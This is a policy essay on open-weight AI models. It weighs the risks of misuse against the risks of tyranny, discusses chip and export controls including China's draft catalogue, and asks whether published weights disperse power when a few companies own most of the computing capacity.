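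Dictatorships have been harder to end, and they have usually ended when people the ruler needed stopped cooperating. In 1980, strikes that spread from the shipyard in Gdańsk forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. The government crushed the union a year later, but by 1989 it needed Solidarity's cooperation, so it agreed to elections, which it lost. In the Philippines in 1986, the defense minister and a senior general abandoned Ferdinand Marcos, crowds surrounded their camp to protect them, and Marcos fled within days. Foreign armies ended Nazi rule in Germany and the Khmer Rouge's rule in Cambodia. Spain's dictatorship ended soon after Francisco Franco died in 1975.

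AI could weaken all of these causes. It could replace the workers who might strike and the soldiers who might defect, and software that reads everyone's messages might find plotters before they act. Outside rivals could not help if one state had permanent military superiority, which Anthropic named as its chief fear in its July statement. A dying ruler could leave AI systems with orders to continue his policies.

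A tyranny could be much worse than past ones without being permanent. Suppose, as an illustration, that a dictatorship has a 3% chance of falling in any year, so it lasts 33 years on average. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.3%, the average would rise to 333 years.

On the other hand, a ruler who depends on AI has new weaknesses. His systems need electricity, spare parts and chips that may come from abroad, and somebody might hack them. He also has to trust the few engineers who can change the systems' instructions, any of whom could turn on him as the general turned on Marcos. Tyranny can last without advanced AI, as North Korea's ruling family has shown by staying in power since 1948. But nobody has yet seen a tyranny that relied on AI, so we can't tell from history how many of the past causes of tyrants' falls it would remove.

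### Keeping the choice open

Tse and colleagues call open release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Keeping a model closed therefore has what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with more information.

Suppose a developer thinks its new model is equally likely to be harmless or dangerous, and a year of testing would show which. If the model is harmless, publishing it is worth 100 to society now or 90 in a year. If it is dangerous, publishing it does 50 worth of damage. Publishing now is therefore worth 25 on average (half of 100 minus half of 50). Waiting is worth 45 on average (half of 90), because the developer will publish only if the model turns out to be harmless. Waiting is better, even though publishing now would do more good than harm on average.

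That advantage disappears if nobody learns anything during the year, or if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime. It also depends on the developer publishing the model if the tests find no serious problem. If the chance of that is below about 56%, waiting is worth less than 25, and society would have done better with the immediate release. A company that earns billions from a closed model has a financial reason to conclude that more testing is needed. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 within nine months, but that model had little commercial value.

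Secrecy therefore keeps the choice of whether to publish open only while somebody, such as a court, a legislature or the company's own staff, can make the holder choose. Suppose the holder might become too powerful for anyone to control during the year of waiting, that publishing would have prevented this, and that the loss would be 500. Publishing immediately would then be the better decision if the chance of this happening were about 4% or more.

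Casper describes a partial solution called split deployment, in which the developer releases some of the model's layers and runs the others on its own machines. Outsiders could then examine most of the model, and the developer could still withdraw it. The technique is not yet reliably secure or efficient. It would also leave users dependent on the developer, so it would do little for people who want a model that nobody can switch off.

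### Comparing the two risks

Both dangers can go into one calculation, if only to show what people are disagreeing about. Let c be the yearly chance of a lasting tyranny if the weights stay closed and o the chance if they are open. T is the loss from a tyranny, A is the loss from a catastrophic attack, and P is the yearly chance that at least one attack succeeds because of the release. Release is better when:

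(c − o) × T > P × A

Suppose that c is 2%, o is 1%, and the two losses are equal. Release is then better if P is below 1%. If a million users each have a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year, P is 1%, and release breaks even, when defenses stop about 99% of attempts. If a tyranny would be ten times as bad as an attack, release would break even at a P of 10%, which corresponds to defenses that stop about 89.5% of attempts. A factor of ten is plausible if, for example, a tyranny would last two centuries, people would recover from an attack in twenty years, and each year would be equally bad.

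The break-even point moves a long way when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Defenses must stop, if the losses are equal | Defenses must stop, if tyranny is ten times worse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 89.5% |
| Release cuts the risk of tyranny only from 2% to 1.9% | 99.9% | 99% |
| 100 million users instead of one million | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| 100,000 users | 90% | Release is better without any defenses |
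| Withholding prevents only 14% of attempts | 92% | Release is better without any defenses |
| Release does not reduce the risk of tyranny | Release is never better | Release is never better |

The first four rows and the last assume that withholding stops every attempt, which favors secrecy. The 14% comes from the earlier calculation for sophisticated attackers, who find a substitute after 5.5 months on average. Amateurs would probably take longer to find one, so their figure should fall between that row and the first.

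Every number here is open to dispute. A 2% yearly risk means a 64% chance of lasting tyranny within fifty years, which many people would call absurd, although someone who expects AI to replace armies soon might not. The size of the losses depends on values as much as facts. Someone who cares most about human survival, and thinks an engineered disease could kill everyone, might count the attack as ten times worse than the tyranny and want defenses that stop 99.9% of attempts. Nobody has measured how many people would try such an attack.

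The share of attempts that fail is slightly easier to estimate, because it includes failure through incompetence. In the laboratory trial with beginners, about 95% of participants with AI failed to complete the three central tasks. That is between 89.5% and 99%, so if it applied to real attackers, the two views about how bad tyranny is would lead to opposite decisions. It probably doesn't apply, because real attackers would face more obstacles than the participants did and some would be better trained.

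Protections inside the model could change the answer even if people still disagree about tyranny. If society's defenses stop 90% of attempts and filtering stops 90% of the rest, together they stop 99%. People who want a counterweight to powerful governments would lose very little from filtering in biology. The formula doesn't suit ordinary hacking, because attacks happen every day and the damage adds up. For hacking, the total extra damage in a year should be compared with 1% of the loss from a tyranny, and release would pass that test much more easily.

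For supporters of open weights, the most important input is the drop in the chance of tyranny from 2% to 1%. If publishing a model does not make tyranny less likely, release is not justified on these grounds even when defenses stop 99.99% of attempts, and supporters have to justify it by cheaper software, better research and independence from suppliers.

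## Can governments stop the spread of model weights?

Withholding a dangerous model achieves little if another company publishes an equivalent one. People who want such models kept private therefore need governments that can reach every developer who might publish. A government could act at several stages, and the later it acts, the more people it has to watch. It could act when companies buy chips, when they train a model, when they copy a rival's model by learning from its answers, when they publish weights, when other firms host those weights, or when people use them.

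### Chips and training runs

Training a strong model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so chips are a natural place for governments to start. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says American limits on chip sales to China have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead, though Chinese companies are finding ways around the limits. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2×10^25 arithmetic operations.

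If an advanced chip completes about 4×10^14 useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would keep 29,000 chips busy for 100 days and use electricity at roughly the rate of 30,000 American homes. Inspectors can find a data center that size. A run of 2×10^25 operations would need about 5,800 chips over the same period, and a company could more easily hide those or rent them abroad.

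As Toner argued, matching a given ability also gets cheaper every year. If the computing power it needs fell to a third each year (an illustrative rate), the number of chips would drop quickly:

| Years from now | Chips needed for 100 days to reach the same ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 |
| 2 | 3,200 |
| 4 | 360 |
| 6 | 40 |

The list of organizations a government has to watch grows from a few giant companies in the first row to every university department with a good computer room in the last.

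A government also has to choose which training runs to regulate. ChinaTalk notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's AI safety law, SB 53, both used a threshold of 10^26 operations. It reports that no released Chinese model had reached that level by 20 October 2026. A rule that required permits only above 10^26 would have missed Kimi K3, the open model that started talk in Washington of a ban.

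American policy on chips has also loosened in some respects. In March the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide, according to GMT8 Press' *Industry Alert Delayed, Trump Administration Withdraws Draft Global Export Ban*. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) describes a policy that reviews chip sales in tiers while encouraging American companies to sell other countries complete packages of AI technology. Every data center built with these exports is another place where somebody could train and publish a model, though the seller can attach conditions.

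Chip limits may even encourage companies to publish weights. Webster points out that Chinese companies short of chips struggle to serve users while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the models for users on their own machines.

### Distillation

A developer with few chips can save computing power by distilling a better model. Amodei wanted governments to stop companies from doing this on an industrial scale. The provider of the better model has the first chance to detect the distillation, because it sees every request.

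This kind of copying is hard to notice, however. Suppose a company needs ten million answers from a model to copy it, and the provider limits each account to 1,000 requests a day. With 100 accounts, the company finishes in 100 days, and each account looks like a busy customer. A limit of 100 requests a day would force it to open 1,000 accounts to finish in the same time, but would also interrupt many honest programmers. If the model has open weights, the company can run it privately, and the developer can't see the requests at all.

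Governments can punish a company after it releases a model. Tech Policy Press reports that some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Such penalties might deter other companies, but they would not make a model that people have already downloaded any less capable. Outsiders also can't tell how much of a model's ability came from distillation, so it is unclear how much stopping it would lengthen the lag.

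### China's draft rules

Most of the capable open models come from China, so Beijing's decisions about publication matter most. Webster wrote in August that the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, and that it had evidently judged the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open models had put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and challenged the high prices of American companies. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might change Beijing's mind, but doubted that fear of dissidents would, since the state already watches online communication closely.

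On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a license or not at all. Xinhua, the state news agency, published the notice as *两部门就修订中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录公开征求意见* (2026). The catalogue has often covered fields in which China leads. CSET's translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, includes battery-making technologies that Beijing added in July 2025.

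Under the draft, a company would need a license to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any one of three tests. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by an American law firm, lists them as:

- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least 2 trillion parameters (weights)
- a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export

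ChinaTalk also treats these as alternatives. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, instead combines them with a requirement that the company trained the model on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. Read this way, the rule would cover fewer models.

Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in the Chinese magazine South Reviews, applied the tests to well-known models.

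| Model | Weights | Test it meets | Already published? | Effect of the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Size | Yes | Outside the controls |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Over 2 trillion | Size | Yes | Published version outside the controls |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Top ten | Yes | Outside the controls |
| ERNIE 5.0 | Over 2 trillion | Size | No | License needed |

A developer can avoid the size test by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights. The top-ten test is much harder to avoid, because the draft names no ranking body and the ranking can be based on performance, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests a model receives. ChinaTalk concludes that a model could qualify by ranking high on one narrow list. Officials would therefore have a lot of discretion.

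In most cases, the draft would not stop companies from publishing weights. It exempts anything already in the public domain. For new open releases, the commerce ministry promised automatic licenses, so a company could usually export as soon as it filed the paperwork. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to hurry, since a model published before the final rules needs no license. But once a government requires applications, it can later start refusing some of them.

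The ministry offers automatic licenses only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The draft prohibits exports of AI that writes malicious code and adapts it to evade detection, if the AI meets certain benchmarks and could attack critical infrastructure, defense or core government systems. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can do this. If it did, the developer could not legally publish the model, and the draft would block the kind of release that critics of open weights fear most.

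Foreign customers could still reach restricted models through apps and APIs without a license. The US government took nearly the opposite approach in June, when it treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's hosted Fable and Mythos models as an export. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an earlier American rule, from January 2025, covered some closed weights but excluded published ones. The government rescinded it in May 2025.

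### Misuse, or protecting a lead?

The commerce ministry's stated reasons resemble the Western case for withholding dangerous models. Its spokesperson said that AI able to write malicious code could attack critical infrastructure, and that non-state actors who obtained it could threaten "the shared security of humanity" (translated in Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). The draft also prohibits exports of technology for making pathogens more dangerous.

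ChinaTalk puts the tests for large models among the rules that mainly protect Chinese companies' intellectual property. This seems right, because a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. Under these tests, a huge model trained to write poetry would need a license, but a small one that helped someone make a pathogen might not. The ministry also promises to remove outdated technology from the catalogue, according to the spokesperson's answers reproduced in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). A model can remain dangerous long after it becomes outdated, so controls meant to protect a lead might end too early.

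One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue appears, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for foreign use, or let a foreign owner take control of it. The ministry can add other cases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with this requirement. The clause on foreign owners would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI startup that had moved to Singapore. Beijing had the purchase reversed, which suggests that a Chinese developer can't escape Beijing's control simply by moving abroad.

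Registration did not stop DeepSeek or MiniMax from releasing models openly or licensing them overseas. Both had registered and done so by 22 October, according to a state-media account in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

### What Chinese companies did next

The public comment period closed on 15 November. On 3 December, *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, still described the rules as a proposal. Several companies had changed their behavior by then.

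Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the latest edition of its flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

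The timing suggests that the draft influenced these companies, but they had other reasons too. Alibaba can earn more from a model that customers have to rent. Z.ai had already staged its release of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. The government had also discussed limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai by July, according to the Reuters report. The companies also had reason to avoid bad publicity, since the security company CrowdStrike reported in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries.

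Whatever the main cause, Chinese companies held back some weights and some abilities before any law required it. The argument that China will publish everything is therefore weaker than it was in the summer. But it is still unclear how much safer the weakened models are, since much of what a model needs to find a flaw also helps it repair one. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, called removing attack material from training a good but imperfect compromise, because no method eliminates the risk. A test like the one the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3 would show how much ability the newer models lost.

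### Are weights speech?

An American government that required a license to publish model weights would have to defend the policy in court, because the First Amendment protects speech and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

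Courts faced a similar question about encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, challenged a rule that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program. A panel of federal appeals judges sided with him in 1999 and treated source code as speech. The court then withdrew the decision to rehear the case with more judges, and the government loosened its rules before they ruled. In 2001 a different appeals court agreed that computer code can be speech, but it upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

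The second decision would probably help a government that wanted to block a dangerous model. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody can read two trillion weights that way. A rule covering any model that can help make a pathogen would also target what the model does. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a model's answers look much more like speech than an unlocked DVD does.

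Even if courts treated weights as speech, a licensing system might survive if it placed strict limits on regulators. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to stop a film, to go to court and prove their case. Regulators could meet such requirements for the few frontier models that companies release each year, but hardly for every modified model on Hugging Face.

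The White House's voluntary testing program currently leaves out open-weight models. Tech Policy Press objects to that exemption but calls a ban on open models a terrible idea. Requiring the same safety tests of open and closed models might be easier to defend in court than a rule that singles out people who publish.

### Hosting and use

After a foreign developer publishes a model, a government can still act against companies that host it. Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes an American debate over measures that include making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table".

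These measures would affect legitimate customers. Z.ai, for example, sells its models through Amazon's cloud service, and Amazon would obey a ban. But someone determined to use Kimi K3 could still download it elsewhere. At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and takes about six hours to download over a fast home connection.

Running K3 is much harder than storing it. A criminal who can't afford 64 specialized chips has to use somebody else's, so hosts that check their customers could keep some people away from the largest models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that companies that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse, but that governments should drop export controls that don't achieve their aims. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight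 Models*, accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right points.

Checking customers who rent computing power would not affect ordinary downloads of model weights. Governments could also require developers to identify everyone who wants the weights, but a commentary in Just Security argues that this would destroy open access while doing little about misuse at home. Either kind of check fails if one careless host skips it.

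A ban on using certain models is even weaker, because investigators can't see what people run on private computers, and anyone who uses a model to hack or poison people is already breaking a more serious law.

### Countries that depend on other people's models

According to another commentary in Just Security, most governments, universities and startups will never be able to train a frontier model and will instead build on open models, adapting them to local languages and laws. If the United States stopped its own companies from publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models, and America would lose influence without slowing China down.

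If Beijing joined Washington in restricting the publication of model weights, other countries would need permission from one of them to get new models. China's commerce ministry has promised easier exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, so a country's access to weights could depend partly on whose organizations it joined. A country without access could keep running the older models it already had. These would be good enough for translating documents or answering questions about taxes, but less useful for defending a power grid against attackers with newer models.

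A treaty that kept dangerous weights private would need to offer something in return to countries without the models. The states that hold the models could guarantee those countries hosted access or help them patch their systems. Otherwise, their governments would have good reason to welcome a developer who ignored the treaty.

### Why control may be futile

The pessimistic case is that a single upload defeats restriction, so it has to work everywhere for as long as a model is dangerous. The number of possible uploaders grows as training gets cheaper. By the fourth year in the earlier example, training the model would take only 360 chips, which a wealthy individual could buy.

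Governments also have reasons to cheat on an agreement to control weights. Each gains customers, influence and goodwill when foreigners build on its companies' models, so each would like the others to hold back while its own companies publish. A July commentary in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals. Even the Chinese draft, the most developed plan to control weights so far, would automatically license open releases. If a state with that much power over its companies is reluctant to stop them from publishing weights, an agreement among many states looks unlikely to last. Working on controls also takes time away from building the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

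### Why a few countries may be enough

The optimistic case depends on how few developers can build a model near the frontier today. Doing so takes thousands of advanced chips and scarce expertise, and nearly all the companies with both are in the United States or China. If those two governments required dangerous models to stay private, the next-best publisher might be a year or more behind. By Commey's formula, if a sophisticated attacker had to wait eighteen months on average instead of six, withholding a model would prevent about 34% of the harm instead of about 15%.

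Cheating on such an agreement would be unusually easy to detect, because nobody can secretly publish a model to the whole world, whereas a state can hide a weapons program for years. If a Chinese or American company broke the rule, the other country's government would know within hours. It couldn't undo the release, but it could respond in kind, which gives both governments a reason to comply. Leaks and thefts would be harder to deal with, because each government could blame a spy or a disloyal employee.

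Some signs suggest the two governments could agree. In September they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. China's commerce ministry says it wants to work with other countries against the uncontrolled spread of AI technology, and Chinese companies have already removed some hacking abilities from models they release.

This case is more convincing for the next two or three years than for the next ten. It is also more convincing for biology, where neither government gains anything from helping strangers make diseases, than for hacking, which both governments do themselves. An agreement about biology could use the global tests that Amodei proposed and include a promise that no company will publish a model that fails them. Such an agreement would restrict very few open models.

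### What effective control would take

A government would first need to know where large numbers of advanced chips are and be able to inspect the buildings that hold them. It would also need the power to stop a training run or order tests before release, with penalties high enough to deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. These powers resemble those governments already have over nuclear plants and new medicines. They would affect a few dozen companies, and most citizens would not notice them.

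To control publication, governments would have to police individuals. One employee with a hard drive can release a model, so companies would have to search and monitor their staff, and the state would have to prosecute people who leaked. It would also have to order Hugging Face and similar sites to remove files, and block foreign sites that refused. Cloud providers would have to identify customers who rent many chips. As training got cheaper, officials would have to apply the same rules to smaller companies, then universities, and eventually hobbyists.

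To stop developers abroad from releasing weights, a government would need sanctions or the kind of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect between great powers. Damaging a foreign data center over a model risks a much larger conflict, and the government would have to act on incomplete evidence about what the model can do.

Recovering copies that people have already downloaded would require the harshest powers, because police would have to search private computers for files that people can encrypt, rename or store offline. Governments already do something like this with images of child sexual abuse. Possessing them is a crime in most countries, police raid homes to find them, and the public strongly supports the law, yet the images still circulate. A ban on possessing a popular language model would have much less support and would turn many ordinary programmers into criminals.

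A government could decline this last set of powers and still delay the most dangerous new models, as long as it accepted that copies people have already downloaded will stay in circulation. Even the milder powers carry risks. An official who can block a release because the model might help terrorists could use that power to protect a favored company from competition, and the public would find it hard to tell the difference if the test results were secret.

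## Do published weights keep power dispersed, and what else could?

Even if governments don't restrict open weights, a few companies may end up in charge of AI. David Sacks wrote in August 2026 that he and his allies consider frontier AI "too powerful to centralize", while Anthropic's Dario Amodei considers it too powerful to distribute (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Sacks assumes that distributing a model distributes the power that comes with it, which is true of some kinds of power but largely false of others.

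### Four kinds of power

Someone who downloads Kimi K3 can use it for as long as they like, but they can't necessarily build a better model from it, serve it to millions of people, or decide how everyone else's AI behaves.

| Power | What the weights give their holder | Who keeps the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model | A copy that nobody can withdraw | Owners of the machines, if the model is very large |
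| Improving it | The ability to adapt it to a task, a language or private records | Developers who can afford to train its successor |
| Running it at scale | Permission, but no chips | Companies with large data centers |
| Setting its rules | Full control over their own copy | The services most people use, and the governments that regulate them |

Scott Alexander was among those who objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, he says he assumed then that AI would consist of clever algorithms, so anyone with a published model could become a frontier developer. He is less worried now because people with an open model can use it "but not improve upon it". That limit also means open release does less to prevent a monopoly.

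Alexander exaggerates slightly. A hospital can train an open model further on its own records and make it much better at the hospital's work, but it can't make the next frontier model that way. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars, and says that the universities behind many of the field's breakthroughs can barely get the computing power.

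Running a model at scale is even more unequal. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If each of the 64 chips were an H100, OpenAI could fill about 26,000 such installations, while a university that rented 64 chips would have one. Newer chips are stronger, so OpenAI could fill fewer than that, but the gap is still very large. It matters for tasks where more computing power gives an advantage, such as searching millions of lines of code for flaws or reading a whole country's messages. It will matter more if AI takes over AI research, because a company could then use its chips to do the work that graduate students do at a university.

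### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. In a separate estimate, it found that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

Amodei used this kind of fact in a post on X on 15 August, replying to the investor Gavin Baker. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power regardless of regulation, because models improve as developers spend more computing power on them. He wrote that open weights help a little, but "they simply shift the concentration somewhat" to whoever has the most chips, roughly the frontier developers and perhaps the hardware companies.

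The ownership figures support his main point, but he is less accurate about who would benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers (those two, xAI, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If open models displaced closed ones, Anthropic would probably lose power, and Amazon and Microsoft would gain it by renting out machines. Both signed the July letter in favor of open weights. Customers would still have more choice, because several cloud companies can offer the same open model.

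The share of computing power outside the top developers may shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15 to 20% of the total at the end of 2025, and both are growing faster than the industry. Epoch AI calculates that if they had 20% and grew a third faster than the industry each year, they would have about 80% within five years. It offers this as a naive illustration and doubts such growth can continue unless AI transforms the economy.

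The big companies also depend on each other in ways that weaken competition. Anthropic rents an entire data center from its rival xAI and more chips from Google and Amazon, which sell models of their own. Anyone offering an open model to millions of people as an alternative might well have to rent the machines from one of these companies.

The best evidence against Amodei is that Chinese companies, with about a twentieth of the world's chips, have produced most of the leading open models and stayed within months of the frontier. In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei attributes much of this to distillation, which he says can bring Chinese models close to American ones but not past them. If he is right, open models stay near the frontier partly by copying the leader, so they can limit the leader's advantage but not take the lead. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to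 the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), however, finds no visible tendency for closed models to pull away and does not rule out that open ones will overtake them.

### Cheap models, and who earns from them

Open models have clearly spread the power to use AI. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Lindy, an American startup with 25 employees. By its own account, Lindy was spending more on Claude each month than on salaries until it switched to DeepSeek-V4 in June and cut the cost by about 95%. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that DeepSeek charges as little as 15 cents for a million tokens of input, while Anthropic charges $4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and that American companies have responded with cheaper models of their own.

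Chinese models, many of them open, now handle about half the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* reports that they processed 111 trillion of its 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November. But OpenRouter handled only about 1% of world spending on running models in 2025, according to MIT Sloan, and it attracts customers who like to switch.

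Most spending on AI models still goes to closed ones. According to the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, even on OpenRouter, closed models had about 80% of the usage and 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, although they cost six times as much on average. In 2026, the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures surveyed nearly 400 people in charge of AI at American companies and found that open models received 4% of what these companies spent on models. Of that 4%, 89% went to Chinese developers. Open models' share of use can be larger than their share of spending, because at a sixth of the price, 4% of the money buys about 20% of the tokens.

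Customers seem to keep closed models for the work they value most. *State of AI* (2026) found this pattern on OpenRouter, where open models mostly handled large volumes of cheaper tasks. A closed developer can also give up some profit on the model and earn it back on related services, such as software that connects the model to a company's data. Amodei grants that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and the spending figures seem to support that qualification.

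Weak revenue also threatens the supply of new open models, because competition keeps prices low and leaves developers little money to train the next one. According to Interconnects, some open developers may run out of money to keep scaling and turn to specialized models. The others need a sponsor with another reason to pay. Nvidia sells more chips when people run open models, and Alibaba sells more cloud services. These reasons can change, as Alibaba showed when it kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private. So the spread of power through open weights depends on a few rich companies continuing to publish.

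### How much a lagging model protects

A supporter of open weights can accept all this and reply that an open model doesn't have to be the best, only good enough that nobody can leave its users with nothing. Alexander describes the choice as one between "free yeomen" and "corporate serfs", and thinks the other ways to stay free are "fewer and harder".

Published weights do guarantee their users a minimum level of capability. A company that already had Kimi K2.7 on its own machines in June could keep working when Anthropic switched off Fable. An open model that translates contracts well doesn't get worse because a better translator exists. Kahn, citing the Financial Times, reports that the British government is now studying what the country would lose if it were cut off from American frontier models. A six-month-old open model would be a decent replacement for much of what it lost.

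It is a much weaker protection against somebody who wants to dominate and has a better model. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every d months, a lag of L months leaves the open model behind by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a lag of six months, this gives:

| AI's abilities double every | Leader's advantage after a six-month lag |
|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times |
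| 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 month | 64 times |

The gap can therefore grow very quickly even while the lag stays at six months. The last rows describe what might happen if AI began to speed up its own development. Developers of open models would speed up too, but they would have fewer chips.

The measured lag is also too short for this purpose, because researchers count it from the day a closed model goes on sale, and company insiders have the model earlier. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. If insiders had a model three months before the public, a six-month lag would become nine months, and the factor in the third row would rise from 8 to about 23.

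That gap matters less where defense has the advantage, but where attack is easier than defense, a newspaper with an older model probably can't keep a determined government out of its computers. It could still use the model to search leaked documents for evidence of crimes, because that doesn't require defeating an opponent. The minimum is therefore fairly secure for commerce and some kinds of scrutiny, but it fails against a hostile leader when attack is easier, which is also when publication is dangerous.

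A limit on how fast leaders can move would make an older model more useful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed such a limit on 30 November as part of his principles for American AI legislation. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. A company six months ahead could get only two or three generations further before others caught up with its starting point. But a secret military project could ignore the rule, and Amodei thinks a secret military model may be the most dangerous kind.

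### Guaranteed access and competing developers

Governments could treat hosted AI somewhat like the telephone network. The law could require a provider to serve every lawful customer on the same terms and get court approval before cutting anyone off. The provider would keep its safeguards and could still report a poisoner. This would prevent a company from excluding competitors or critics, as long as the courts worked quickly.

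Nobody has tried a guarantee of this kind for frontier models. In Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted-access program, the company decides which customers get access. The June order was the closest thing to a test, and hosted access failed it because the government itself closed the service. A guarantee would have helped only if a judge could have suspended the order within a few days.

Hosted access also isn't private. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* notes that Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days. Stored requests help investigators trace an attack, but a journalist investigating the government may not want theirs kept. One compromise is for a trusted operator in another country to run a copy of the model on its own machines, so that Washington couldn't switch it off remotely, but each copy would be another target for thieves.

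Competition among several developers protects customers without relying on any company's promise. Such competition has been normal in the industry, and people who lost access to Fable in June could switch to OpenAI or Google. It still requires trusting the companies not to collude and to guard their weights well. Competition does little against a government, because the same president can give orders to all three companies. Having developers in several democracies would be a better safeguard than having several in California.

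Regulation could either disperse power or concentrate it. Amodei says Anthropic favors rules that burden the leaders most, such as California's SB 53, which exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. His plan to slow development would also restrain only the best models and leave others free to catch up. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* predicts instead that only rich companies could afford to comply. Kahn replies that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, but opening a restaurant doesn't cost billions of dollars. Exemptions for small companies are a better answer, though they don't help a newcomer that has just grown large enough to threaten Anthropic.

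### Outside auditors and hidden loyalties

Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and he wants the government to be able to block models that fail their tests. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and September's voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates similar steps for the industry. Evaluators with no loyalty to the company could notice if its leaders began using an unreleased model for their own ends, which customers could not see.

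The public has to trust the evaluators, and The American Conservative gives reasons not to. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. It also says that METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack and takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from an organization whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president. None of this shows that either evaluator is dishonest. Companies also pay their own financial auditors, and after Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors. AI evaluators probably need a similar inspector. Amodei supports a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves, but such a body would be a weaker check on its largest members.

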